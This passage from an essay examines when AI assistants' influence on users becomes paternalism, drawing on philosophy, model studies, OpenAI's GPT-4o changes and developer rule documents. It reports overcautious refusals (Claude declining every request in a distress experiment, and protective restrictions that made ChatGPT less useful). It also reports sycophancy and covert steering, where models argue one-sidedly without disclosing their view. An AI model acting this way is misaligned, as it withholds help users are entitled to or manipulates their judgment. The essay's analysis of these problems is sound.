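The scores alone can't supply that view, as Carroll and colleagues show with two stories. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see but will want more of once he believes them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and wants to be left alone. Once she has more energy, she will be glad of the nudges and want them even when she is tired. In both stories, the person scores the AI's action at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob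 alone but nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only these scores can lead to both choices.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to an AI trying to influence them, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. But an assistant can't avoid changing people altogether, even if it never argues for a position. In the four-week trial, even the coldest, most formal versions became more appealing as people used them. An AI that never changed what anyone wanted would also be a poor teacher or therapist.

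A good piano teacher changes what a pupil enjoys, and the lessons still work if the teacher says so openly. If an AI companion told Ruth that it had said "I missed you" to get her to come back, the remark would probably lose much of its effect. When influence depends on the person not understanding it, that is a reason to distrust the approval that follows. But openness isn't enough to make approval trustworthy, since a gambling company could openly say that it wants people to play more.

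It also matters whether the change brings the person anything besides a stronger wish for whatever caused it. A pupil who wants more lessons but plays no better has not learned much. Similarly, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking AI increased demand for AI companionship without being more helpful or improving well-being. Diana's nudges would pass this test if she slept better or could climb the stairs more easily, which someone could check without relying on her new enthusiasm for exercise.

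The test is harder to apply when the new taste is itself the benefit. A pupil who comes to love Bach may gain nothing else from it, and only someone who has acquired the taste can judge its worth. Ruth could make the same argument about her evenings with the companion. As with the lunch club, her judgment would be more credible if she had recently tried the alternative.

A company that sells a companion also has a financial reason to increase demand for it. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), there is still little direct evidence that AI products in use shape people's preferences for commercial gain, although experiments show that conversations with AI can change beliefs and attitudes. The motive alone doesn't make the influence illegitimate, since piano teachers are also paid by the lesson. But a pupil's family can hear whether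 the playing has improved, while Ruth's renewed subscription shows only that she wants to continue.

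## When serving a user's good becomes paternalism

Suppose the company behind Ruth's companion became convinced that the companion was keeping her from her friends. The company could have it mention the lunch club, refuse to chat after 9 p.m., or become slightly duller each week until she went out. All three would aim at the same benefit, and any of them might work. But most people would mind the third far more than the first, even if the company was right about Ruth. Philosophers who write about paternalism have tried to explain why.

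### What makes an act paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something if:

1. it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. the other person has not consented to it, and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

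A companion that stopped at nine to save electricity would not meet the third condition, because it would not be acting for Ruth's good. If Ruth had set it to stop at nine herself, it would not meet the second, because she would have consented. Mentioning the lunch club does not meet the first, because she can ignore the suggestion. An older wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia did not mention belief, which left it unclear whether a well-meant blunder counted as paternalism. The newer wording mentions belief, so such a blunder counts. Whether a chatbot believes anything is disputed, so the third condition usually has to be judged by the reasons of the people who wrote its rules and trained it.

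In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg asked when such interference could be justified and distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as the claim that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalists would sometimes override voluntary, informed choices too. Feinberg also allowed brief interference to find out whether a choice was voluntary, and he required stronger evidence that it was when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse.

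The usual illustration of soft paternalism is Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If he learns of the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Feinberg doubted that seizing him counts as paternalism, since it protects him from something he never chose.

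Dana resembles the man on the bridge if she broke off contact because she wrongly thought her sister had told their parents. But there is plenty of time to warn her, so the soft view supports telling her about the letter but not stopping her from sending a message once she knows.

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong define paternalism in ways that don't require any loss of liberty. For Shiffrin, it means substituting one's own judgment or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs, because one thinks one's own is better. LSE's *Identity Threat* gives the example of Tina, who makes Ursula's educational choices for her. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about where to study, but probably not that this entitles Tina to choose. She can resent the interference even if she ends up at a better university.

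Quong puts more weight on the helper's opinion of the person being helped. On his account, people act paternalistically when they try to benefit someone because they doubt that person's ability to decide well, even with the relevant information. Giving someone information is therefore a poor example of paternalism, because the helper assumes that the person can use it.

### Seven things an assistant could do

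Dana asks the assistant to confirm that she was right and to draft a message ending contact with her sister. The table covers the case where the company's rules for the assistant are meant only for Dana's own good and she has not agreed to them.

| What the assistant does | Dworkin: does it interfere with her autonomy? | Shiffrin: does it substitute another judgment for hers? | Quong: does it express doubt about her ability to decide? |
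|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her something she doesn't want to hear | No | No | No |
| Openly disagrees | No | No | Usually not |
| Asks how she knows what her sister did | No, unless she must answer to get help | No, with the same exception | Usually not |
| Adds a warning | Not if it appears once | No | Yes, if she plainly knows already |
| Declines to draft the message | Barely, since she can write it | Yes | Yes |
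| Moves her to another model without asking | Yes, if she chose the first one | Yes | Yes |
| Steers her covertly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three accounts differ most over declining to write the message. Dana could write it herself in five minutes, so it is hard to argue that a refusal interferes with her liberty. But if the company refuses because it thinks she should stay in touch with her sister, it is using its control over the assistant to act on its own view of her family.

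In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested how three models handle requests from a distressed user. In a scripted conversation, the user said they had felt like they were dying that day and that people treated them as past their prime at thirty. Depending on the version, the user then asked for a luxury item that would look impressive, a way to meet someone famous, or help losing weight, possibly through appetite suppressants and surgery. Lee sent each version to each model 100 times.

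In more than 90% of replies, all three models told the user that what they wanted would not fix the underlying problem. Claude never supplied the requested help in 300 sessions, and in the luxury-item version it asked an average of four questions per reply. By contrast, GPT 5.4 went along with the request in 274 sessions and Grok 4.1 in 296.

Lee considers both patterns failures and proposes that a reply should include one small hint at another explanation for the distress, without contesting the user's goal. But on Shiffrin's account, saying "a bag won't make them respect you" and then suggesting a bag is close to what respect requires. The appetite suppressants are different because the risk is greater and the user's distress gives a soft paternalist some reason to pause. The experiment had no real user, so it can't show which approach helps people. Lee also set the models' randomness to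 zero, so the 900 sessions are closer to nine answers read many times.

Covert steering is easier to condemn but harder to notice. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no agreed answer. Each model first had to pick a side, and then a user who leaned one way asked it for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user and model agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention that it had a view.

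All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so a lack of ability does not explain why they favored their own side. Although the user could see the arguments, they had no way of knowing that the model would have argued less critically if they had leaned the other way.

Whether this counts as paternalism depends on the definition. Under the definition in *Internal and External Paternalism*, interfering with a person's decision-making can be paternalistic even if it leaves every option open. But that definition, like Dworkin's, also requires the act to be for the person's own good, and nobody appears to have designed these models to lean for the user's benefit. Pradhan and colleagues cite a looser term, "algorithmic paternalism", for any system that replaces the user's judgment with its own on questions that have no right answer.

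### Declining to flatter

If a friend doesn't believe Dana was right and so won't say she was, the friend is refusing to lie, not managing her life. The friend would refuse even if the lie were harmless. An assistant trained to be honest for the same reason doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, that the act be done for the person's own good. It also doesn't meet his first, that the act interfere with the person's autonomy, because Dana's control over her own life doesn't include a right to insincere agreement from others.

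Flattery can itself be paternalistic. If a company had its assistant tell Dana she was blameless because it thought she couldn't cope with the truth, the company would be withholding something relevant to her decision, without her consent and for her own good. That would meet all three of Dworkin's conditions and Quong's test.

A user can also knowingly ask for one-sided support. If Dana says, "I know there's another side, but tonight I just want someone on mine," she has no false belief to correct. An assistant could support her honestly by telling her what she did well and why her anger makes sense. Insisting on her sister's point of view then would be harder to defend, since Dana has said she knows there is another side.

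### Objections to overriding a user

As Arneson states it, the case for paternalism is that if we can keep people from harming themselves, we have no reason not to. Opponents have given several reasons not to, and some apply much more strongly to AI companies than to friends.

One argument against paternalism is that the person who interferes may be wrong about the individual. Pope, who defends some hard paternalism, calls this the argument from "paternalistic distance". The best-known version is Mill's point about ordinary people's knowledge of their own circumstances. In experiments reported in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), participants who could impose an option on someone else used information about that person's preference, but gave their own preference about as much weight. They were also more likely to impose an option with no risk. Most preferred to let the other person make an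 informed decision, but those who intervened were less likely to provide information.

If a company's staff behave similarly, their assistant will be more cautious than many users would want and will act on many false alarms. This is a strong objection to refusing to help but a weak one to asking a question.

Under the objection from disrespect, Ursula has a complaint against Tina even if Tina chose well. Arneson describes a similar argument from a right of autonomy that holds whatever the consequences. It is hard to say how much this complaint should weigh against a serious harm. Few people would leave someone on Mill's bridge to avoid insulting them, but the insult is a much larger part of what is at stake when an adult who knows the facts wants to end a difficult relationship.

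People may also lose practice in choosing. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticises Sunstein's proposal for "Choice Engines", which recommend products to suit a person's needs. Someone who accepts a recommendation may get a better car without weighing the trade-offs or asking herself what she cares about, and *Brave New Nudge* argues that these abilities weaken without use. Whether that matters depends on the choice. Most people can get by as poor judges of cars, but Dana will have more quarrels with people she loves, so she needs the practice. The objection also applies to an assistant that simply tells her she was right, since she gets a verdict without having to think about the quarrel. Asking her a good question would give her more practice than a refusal or a compliment.

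A developer's own interests can also influence its rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That is a normal aim for a company, but it means a user who gets a helpline number instead of an answer can't tell whether the company was worried about the user or about a lawsuit. Subscription income, on the other hand, gives a company a reason to please users who would be better off with less pleasing answers. Neither motive makes a rule wrong, but both are reasons not to take a company's word that a rule serves its users.

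Finally, a company applies one policy to millions of people, whereas a counsellor can be firm with Dana and gentle with the next client, and can change course if firmness fails. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, called paternalism "impure" when protecting one group means restricting other people as well. Most rules for a chatbot are impure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Restricting everyone to protect them would have affected over 600 users for each one the restriction was meant to protect.

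### What defenders can say in reply

Developers' choices in training determine whether an assistant tends to agree with users, object or take no position. Pradhan and colleagues found that on public policy, three of the six models mostly followed the user's leaning, one pushed its own view, and two reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. None of these tendencies leaves users entirely unaffected, since even a model that follows their leaning strengthens it. So a developer can't avoid paternalism just by relying on user approval.

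But this reply only shows that influence is unavoidable. A shopkeeper has to put something at eye level, but that doesn't justify hiding the cigarettes from a customer who asks for them. Because no default is neutral, developers have reason to choose defaults with users' good in mind and to let people change them.

A second reply is that the company is not an outsider like Mill's interfering neighbour. If the company trained a companion to say "I missed you", and Ruth grew attached to it partly because of that, the company would be changing its own conduct by toning the companion down. We don't usually call it paternalism when a manufacturer removes a fault from a toaster. This reply is strong when the company created the want it now refuses to satisfy, but weaker when users know about the feature and want it anyway, because whether the feature is a fault then depends on somebody's view of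 what is good for them.

The strongest reply is that approval may rest on a false belief. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* observes that anyone who wants to correct a choice needs a standard of correctness, which is hard to find if people have no stable preferences. Correcting a false belief about who opened a letter requires no such standard. The false belief also makes Dana's choice less than fully voluntary, which meets Feinberg's condition for stepping in. But this reply justifies very little beyond correcting the belief, because once Dana knows about the letter, her wish to be left alone counts as much as anyone's.

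### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o in April, but many users still found the model warmer than its successor. Some protested that they had built their work around it, and others wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

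OpenAI presented the removal of GPT-4o as a simplification, with a single system choosing the right model for each request, though both critics and supporters have described it as weaning people off an unhealthy attachment. If simplification was the reason, the removal was not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, just as discontinuing a car is not. Users could fairly complain that OpenAI gave no warning before removing something they relied on, and they wouldn't need to show that GPT-4o was good for them.

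In the same post, Altman said OpenAI would be proud if people relied heavily on ChatGPT while making progress towards their own goals and becoming more satisfied with their lives over years. He said it would be bad if they felt better after talking to it but were unknowingly moving away from their longer-term well-being, however they defined it. This standard lets users judge later whether they benefited, but it leaves open who decides that someone is being harmed without knowing it. Altman also told an interviewer that some users had asked for the flattering version back because nobody else in their lives had ever encouraged them. Like Ruth's contentment, such a request may reflect a lack of other support as much as the quality of the model.

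### Moving emotional conversations to another model

The dispute over routing is a clearer test. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It said it would do this because reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Late that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages.

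Users complained that they had paid to use a particular model, that nobody had told them when ChatGPT switched them to another, and that ordinary talk about grief or affection seemed to trigger the switch. Many said OpenAI was treating them like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system for sensitive and emotional topics, that it switched models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

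This comes close to meeting all of Dworkin's conditions. The users had made an explicit choice, and OpenAI overrode it without their agreement, at least partly for their good. But the third condition requires that it acted only for their good, and OpenAI may also have been responding to a lawsuit filed a week before the announcement by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide. Shiffrin's account covers the case more easily, because OpenAI put its judgment in place of the users' even if it had a second motive.

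Whether the paternalism was soft or hard depended on the user. Someone in an acute crisis may be unable to make a sound choice between models, and clinicians later found fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is a good argument for switching that person to another model, but it doesn't apply to a widower who is sad but lucid and likes how GPT-4o writes. In October, Altman acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had none.

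OpenAI could have addressed much of the complaint while keeping the protection. It could have shown users a notice when it switched models, explained why, and let those who were not in danger switch back. That would have treated them as people who could judge the matter. Letting users ask which model was active was a poor substitute, because they had to suspect a switch before they would ask.

In August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any further withdrawal of GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It also said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped newer models and their personality settings. The 0.1% figure understates demand, because people on the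 free plan could not select GPT-4o.

The reasons were again mainly commercial, though OpenAI was by then defending several lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. If the company thought the model was dangerous, users deserved to know, since that might have changed what they wanted. If it just no longer wanted to run the model, the decision wasn't paternalistic, and the question is whether two weeks' notice was enough.

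The strong protests over losing GPT-4o don't show whether it was good for the people who protested. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to relationship-seeking AI, with no detectable effect on their well-being. Losing a companion can still hurt someone who has little other company.

### Rules for Claude and GPT

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now, without being paternalistic, and to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them".

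The second of these instructions makes the user the judge of their own good, while the first expects Claude to notice when what the user wants now conflicts with how their life will go. To help with that, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. They write that people generally see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Relying on common opinion in this way is a form of third-party assessment. It is more modest than a company's own theory of the good life, but it gives little help with someone like Ruth, about whom sensible people would disagree.

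The document is more specific about whose judgment counts when users rely on Claude. Claude should accept the kinds of reliance that a user "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want some code without wanting to learn to write it, so Claude should just provide it, unless they have said they want to improve. This standard uses the user's idealized judgment, and it works well for code because almost any way of imagining the user's reflection gives the same answer. Joe Carlsmith, one of the document's lead authors, argued in a 2021 essay that different ways of idealizing a person can give different results. We should expect that to happen with emotional reliance.

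Claude may also reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest, which gives it some authority to assess the user. But the recommended response is mild. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This leaves the decision with the user and passes every test in the table.

The document gives the user authority over matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. By analogy, Claude should tell Dana its concerns about her message and then help her write it. In Lee's experiment, Claude didn't do this even when the subject was a designer bag, although the user's opening remark about dying may explain some of its caution. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's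 behaviour may not always match the document.

They also warn that protective rules could teach a model the wrong priorities. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help when emotions came up, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might come to put covering itself ahead of meeting people's needs. The objection about the developer's interests therefore also applies to what a model learns from training.

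OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The revision drops most detailed guidance on style, but the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. Dana can therefore ask for someone on her side, but the model shouldn't take her side just because she seems to want it.

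Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new text on paternalism. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret. The model can raise such points, but it must not act on a guess about the user's final choice as if the user had made that choice.

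The Spec therefore uses idealized judgment to decide what the model should mention, and leaves the decision to the actual user. Idealized judgment serves as evidence but has no authority over the user's choice. This avoids its main danger, which is that someone else's guess about what Dana would want if she were informed replaces her own judgment. Dana can correct the guess if it is wrong.

Claude's constitution takes much the same position on ordinary decisions. It leaves the assistant more room to judge what would be good for the user, while the Spec is more explicit about what the assistant may not do with that judgment. Neither document lets the user decide everything. OpenAI sets safety boundaries that users can't remove, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude forbid emotionally difficult topics even when users ask about them. Such a ban may frustrate someone who needs to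 talk, but it isn't paternalism if the business imposes it for its own reasons.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example is open to this criticism, since hardly anyone minds being asked "are you sure?" once. It is much harder to know what to do the twentieth time Ruth says she would rather stay in, because questions begin to look like pressure after the first few. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

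*Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", where users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets those goals for them. When the user has consented, Dworkin's second condition for paternalism is not met. If Ruth had asked her companion in January to keep reminding her about the lunch club, the twentieth reminder would not be paternalistic, at least until she told it to stop.

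## Whether an earlier decision can overrule present contentment

Suppose Ruth had gone further in January and told her companion to keep mentioning the lunch club even if she later told it to stop. Ulysses gives his crew a similar order in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he plugs the crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he begs, they row on, holding him against his will for his own good. Few people would call them paternalistic, because he chose beforehand whose judgment they should follow.

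Prior authorization is permission a user gives in advance for an assistant to challenge or resist what the user later wants. The user has consented and chosen whose judgment will count, which seems to answer the charge of paternalism, but how well it works depends on what has happened to the user since then.

### Agreeing to treatment in advance

A person who is well can use a psychiatric advance directive to record how they want staff to treat them in a future crisis. Some people go further and sign a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, they can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Self-binding directives suit illnesses that come and go, such as bipolar disorder. During a manic episode, someone may feel wonderful, refuse treatment and behave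 in ways that conflict with values they have held for years.

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had a directive and 13 professionals who worked with directives. Psychiatric staff often can't tell when a directive should take effect. One person found it hard to say when ordinary excitement became the start of mania. Another had a sister who rang to warn that things were going badly. Staff had seen the patient the day before and thought nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister was proved right. An AI companion would usually have less information than either the sister or the staff.

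Most people who make advance directives still approve of them later. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, describe a British trial of crisis plans that patients drew up with their clinical teams. Soon afterwards, 90% of the 44 people interviewed said they would recommend such a plan to others. At 15 months, 82% of 50 people said the same. The share who felt more in control of their illness fell further, from 71% to 56%. In an American study, many people complained that staff had not consulted or honoured their directives, but most still approved of having one. Patients in London also doubted that staff would honour their documents in a crisis, according to Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*.

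Someone who recommends a plan would not necessarily be glad that staff enforced it over their objections. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that 77% of 932 people with the condition thought a directive should hold even if the person who wrote it no longer agreed with it during an episode. Most supporters who gave reasons said that illness distorted their thinking, while some opponents regarded their thinking when unwell as valid. Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

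*Why have I not been told about this?* reports that only 88 people in the same survey had a directive that staff had used in a crisis, and that 55% of these people were happy with how this had gone. Self-binding directives had no legal force in Britain, so this figure doesn't show how people feel after staff have enforced one. The seven Dutch patients had enforceable directives and raised no fundamental objection to them, but people who disliked the idea would probably not have signed one.

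### Margo

End-of-life directives also seem stable, at least while the people who wrote them are well enough to answer questions. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed more than 5,700 Dutch people with directives for up to six years. After an event such as an illness or a bereavement, about 97–98% said their preferences had stayed the same or grown stronger. But these people belonged to two associations with firm views about the end of life, and the study relied on them to notice when their own preferences changed. People who no longer remember what they signed or why also can't answer a questionnaire about it.

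*Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts how a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know Margo when she had advanced dementia. Firlik found her severely incapacitated but also "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) asked readers to imagine that years earlier Margo had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought a life without capacities such as self-awareness was not worth living. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

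Ronald Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life good as a whole. Someone who cares about being a good parent, for example, would think their life had gone worse if they failed, even if they had enjoyed themselves. Dworkin argued that Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so she can't have revised the view she held earlier. Her critical interests therefore still count against treatment. He added that respecting autonomy means letting people shape their lives according to their own character, and that only the earlier Margo could do that.

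This argument works only if Margo is the same person before and after dementia. Some philosophers hold that a person ceases to exist once dementia has destroyed every important link of memory and personality. On that view, the directive would be one woman's instruction about another woman's life. Ronald Dworkin rejected that view in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which also contrasts seeing someone as they are now with seeing them in the light of their whole life.

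Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. If doctors followed Margo's directive, she would lose a life she likes for the sake of a concern she no longer has. Dresser also doubted that people who sign such directives know enough about what dementia will be like for them. When Margo was healthy, she was partly an outsider to the life she was judging, and outsiders often underestimate how satisfied disabled people are.

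But the healthy Margo could have predicted her later happiness correctly and still refused treatment, because her objection was not that she would be miserable. Evidence that she is happy now can't refute that objection, but the objection still has to be weighed against the fact that a decision made now can change only what happens to her from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* presents this fact as the most straightforward challenge to the earlier self's authority.

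In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) instead questioned whether people with dementia have lost as much as Ronald Dworkin assumed. Dworkin's account of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or think it important to help others, but be too confused to work out how to act on these values. On Jaworska's view, the values still have authority, and the person who makes decisions for her should help her live by them. If a woman who once put independence above everything now cares most about her grandchildren, that is a strong reason to treat her.

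Firlik's remark doesn't show whether this applies to Margo, because a person can be happy without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense. If Margo only enjoys each day as it comes, the case for the antibiotics depends on Dresser's argument.

### A later self who can say no

Ruth's case is much easier. Even Ronald Dworkin didn't think people lose authority over their lives just because they can't make one complicated medical decision, and Ruth can make all her own decisions. Medical ethicists broadly agree that doctors must defer to patients who have the mental capacity to decide, so a directive normally guides treatment only after the patient loses that capacity. In June, Ruth is as competent as she was in January and has had five more months to find out what she likes. If she tells the companion to stop mentioning the lunch club, she has changed her mind, and the earlier instruction lapses.

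Some Ulysses contracts are meant to bind people even while they are competent. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* gives the example of a drug user who wants to give in to a craving. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* instead proposes a model that staff could enforce only after the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. It is unclear which case Ulysses resembles, since the song might destroy his judgment or only give him an overwhelming desire. Either way, his crew are preventing his death, and he will be free again once the ship has passed. Ruth, by contrast, risks only a quiet evening, and the companion's reminders have no natural end.

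For most users, then, an advance instruction is a standing request that holds until they withdraw it.

### Choosing a coach

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed an opt-in well-being mode based on this kind of revocable consent. The user would choose one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If Dana wanted a message ending contact with her sister, a concierge would write it. A collaborator might first ask what she hoped the message would achieve, and a coach might ask how she knew who had told their parents.

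They argue that current assistants act as concierges by default and have few options between compliance and refusal. A coach could begin with a nudge, then challenge the user openly and, when the stakes were higher, suggest outside help. It would also look for patterns within a conversation or over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wanted it to take a different role.

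The coach would give a short reason for each objection, based on the evidence or the user's goals. The user could overrule the objection, change the goal or leave the mode. "You said in January that you wanted to see more people" is easier for Ruth to answer than a general warning about loneliness, because she can say that she no longer wants to.

Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. For instance, "coach" may sound more admirable than "concierge". They also think a menu of roles would not be enough if developers kept training the underlying model for approval, which would pull every role back towards agreement. They report no trial of such a mode, so it is still unknown whether people who chose the coach would be better off.

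### Disagreeing for the user's own reasons

People may accept disagreement more readily when it appeals to their own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a study of 121 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

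One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. If a participant valued caring for others above achievement, the researchers took the party to be the option that person's values favoured. The advisers then replied as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | How often participants chose this kind of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision, same values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
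| Same decision, different values | Go to the party | Going strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Different decision, same values | Stay home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

The percentages cover all eight dilemmas and show how many participants would want to ask each adviser about a similar decision. They suggest that a coach could disagree with people without driving them away, as long as it argued from what they cared about.

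A less encouraging explanation is that some people who valued friendship may have wanted to stay home all along, and the adviser they chose gave them a caring reason to do it. That would be closer to flattery than to coaching. The preference was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against self-interest, where such a reason would be most welcome. Park and colleagues worked out the favoured decision from questionnaire scores. They didn't ask participants what they would do or measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

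The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants wanted no adviser in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message and 38% about letting one act for them. These choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks involved different situations. But consulting and acting used the same six situations, so the gap is good evidence that people who would let an AI advise them may not want it to act. If Ruth asked a coach to challenge her, the coach would need separate permission to book her a place at the lunch club.

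### Standards that come with the role

A coach also needs a standard for deciding when to challenge someone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant's standard should come from its role. Because a person's preferences change and no one version of them is clearly the right one to serve, the paper proposes aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. The assistant would still need to learn each user's preferences, but they would not define good help.

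They think developers already do something like this but don't describe it that way. The people who compare answers for training usually judge them by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than just reporting which answers they would enjoy as users.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. If a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate request. It also lets those values change, and doesn't manipulate or restrict them.

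Ruth's companion could therefore remind her in June of what she said in January, but it couldn't treat January's wish as what she really wants or make its conversation duller to get her out of the house. It is less clear how long the reminders should continue. Respecting her values seems to favour her January wish, while letting those values change favours what she says in June.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in such standards to negotiate and agree on them. A public standard for coaches would let Ruth know what she was agreeing to, but a standard that suits most people could still be wrong for her.

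### Who would ask for the ropes

Ulysses knew about the Sirens because the goddess Circe had warned him, but many users have had no such warning. In the survey by Gergel and colleagues, 36% of those who supported self-binding directives and gave reasons had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of those who rejected them. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that people seek protection after they have seen what can happen without it. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs and still approved of the conversation would have lacked this reason to choose a coach.

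People may want a protection even when few of them take it up. Scholten and colleagues cite an American survey in which 66–77% of psychiatric patients wanted an advance directive if they could get help with it, but only 4–13% had one. In a trial that offered such help, 61% completed a directive, compared with 3% of the control group. An assistant could similarly offer to explain the coach at sign-up, which would help people who want one but haven't arranged it. It would do less for people who see nothing to guard against, and the Dutch interviewees named lack of insight as one reason few patients sign self-binding directives. Providers therefore can't leave honesty and reasonable challenge to an optional mode, because the people who most need them may never switch it on.

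### Ropes the user can untie

The ropes would not have saved Ulysses if he could have untied them. Ruth, however, can dismiss her coach on the evening when she least wants to go out, which may be when its advice would help her most. But if the company stopped her from dismissing the coach, it would be refusing to obey a competent adult, and her consent in January would do little to justify that.

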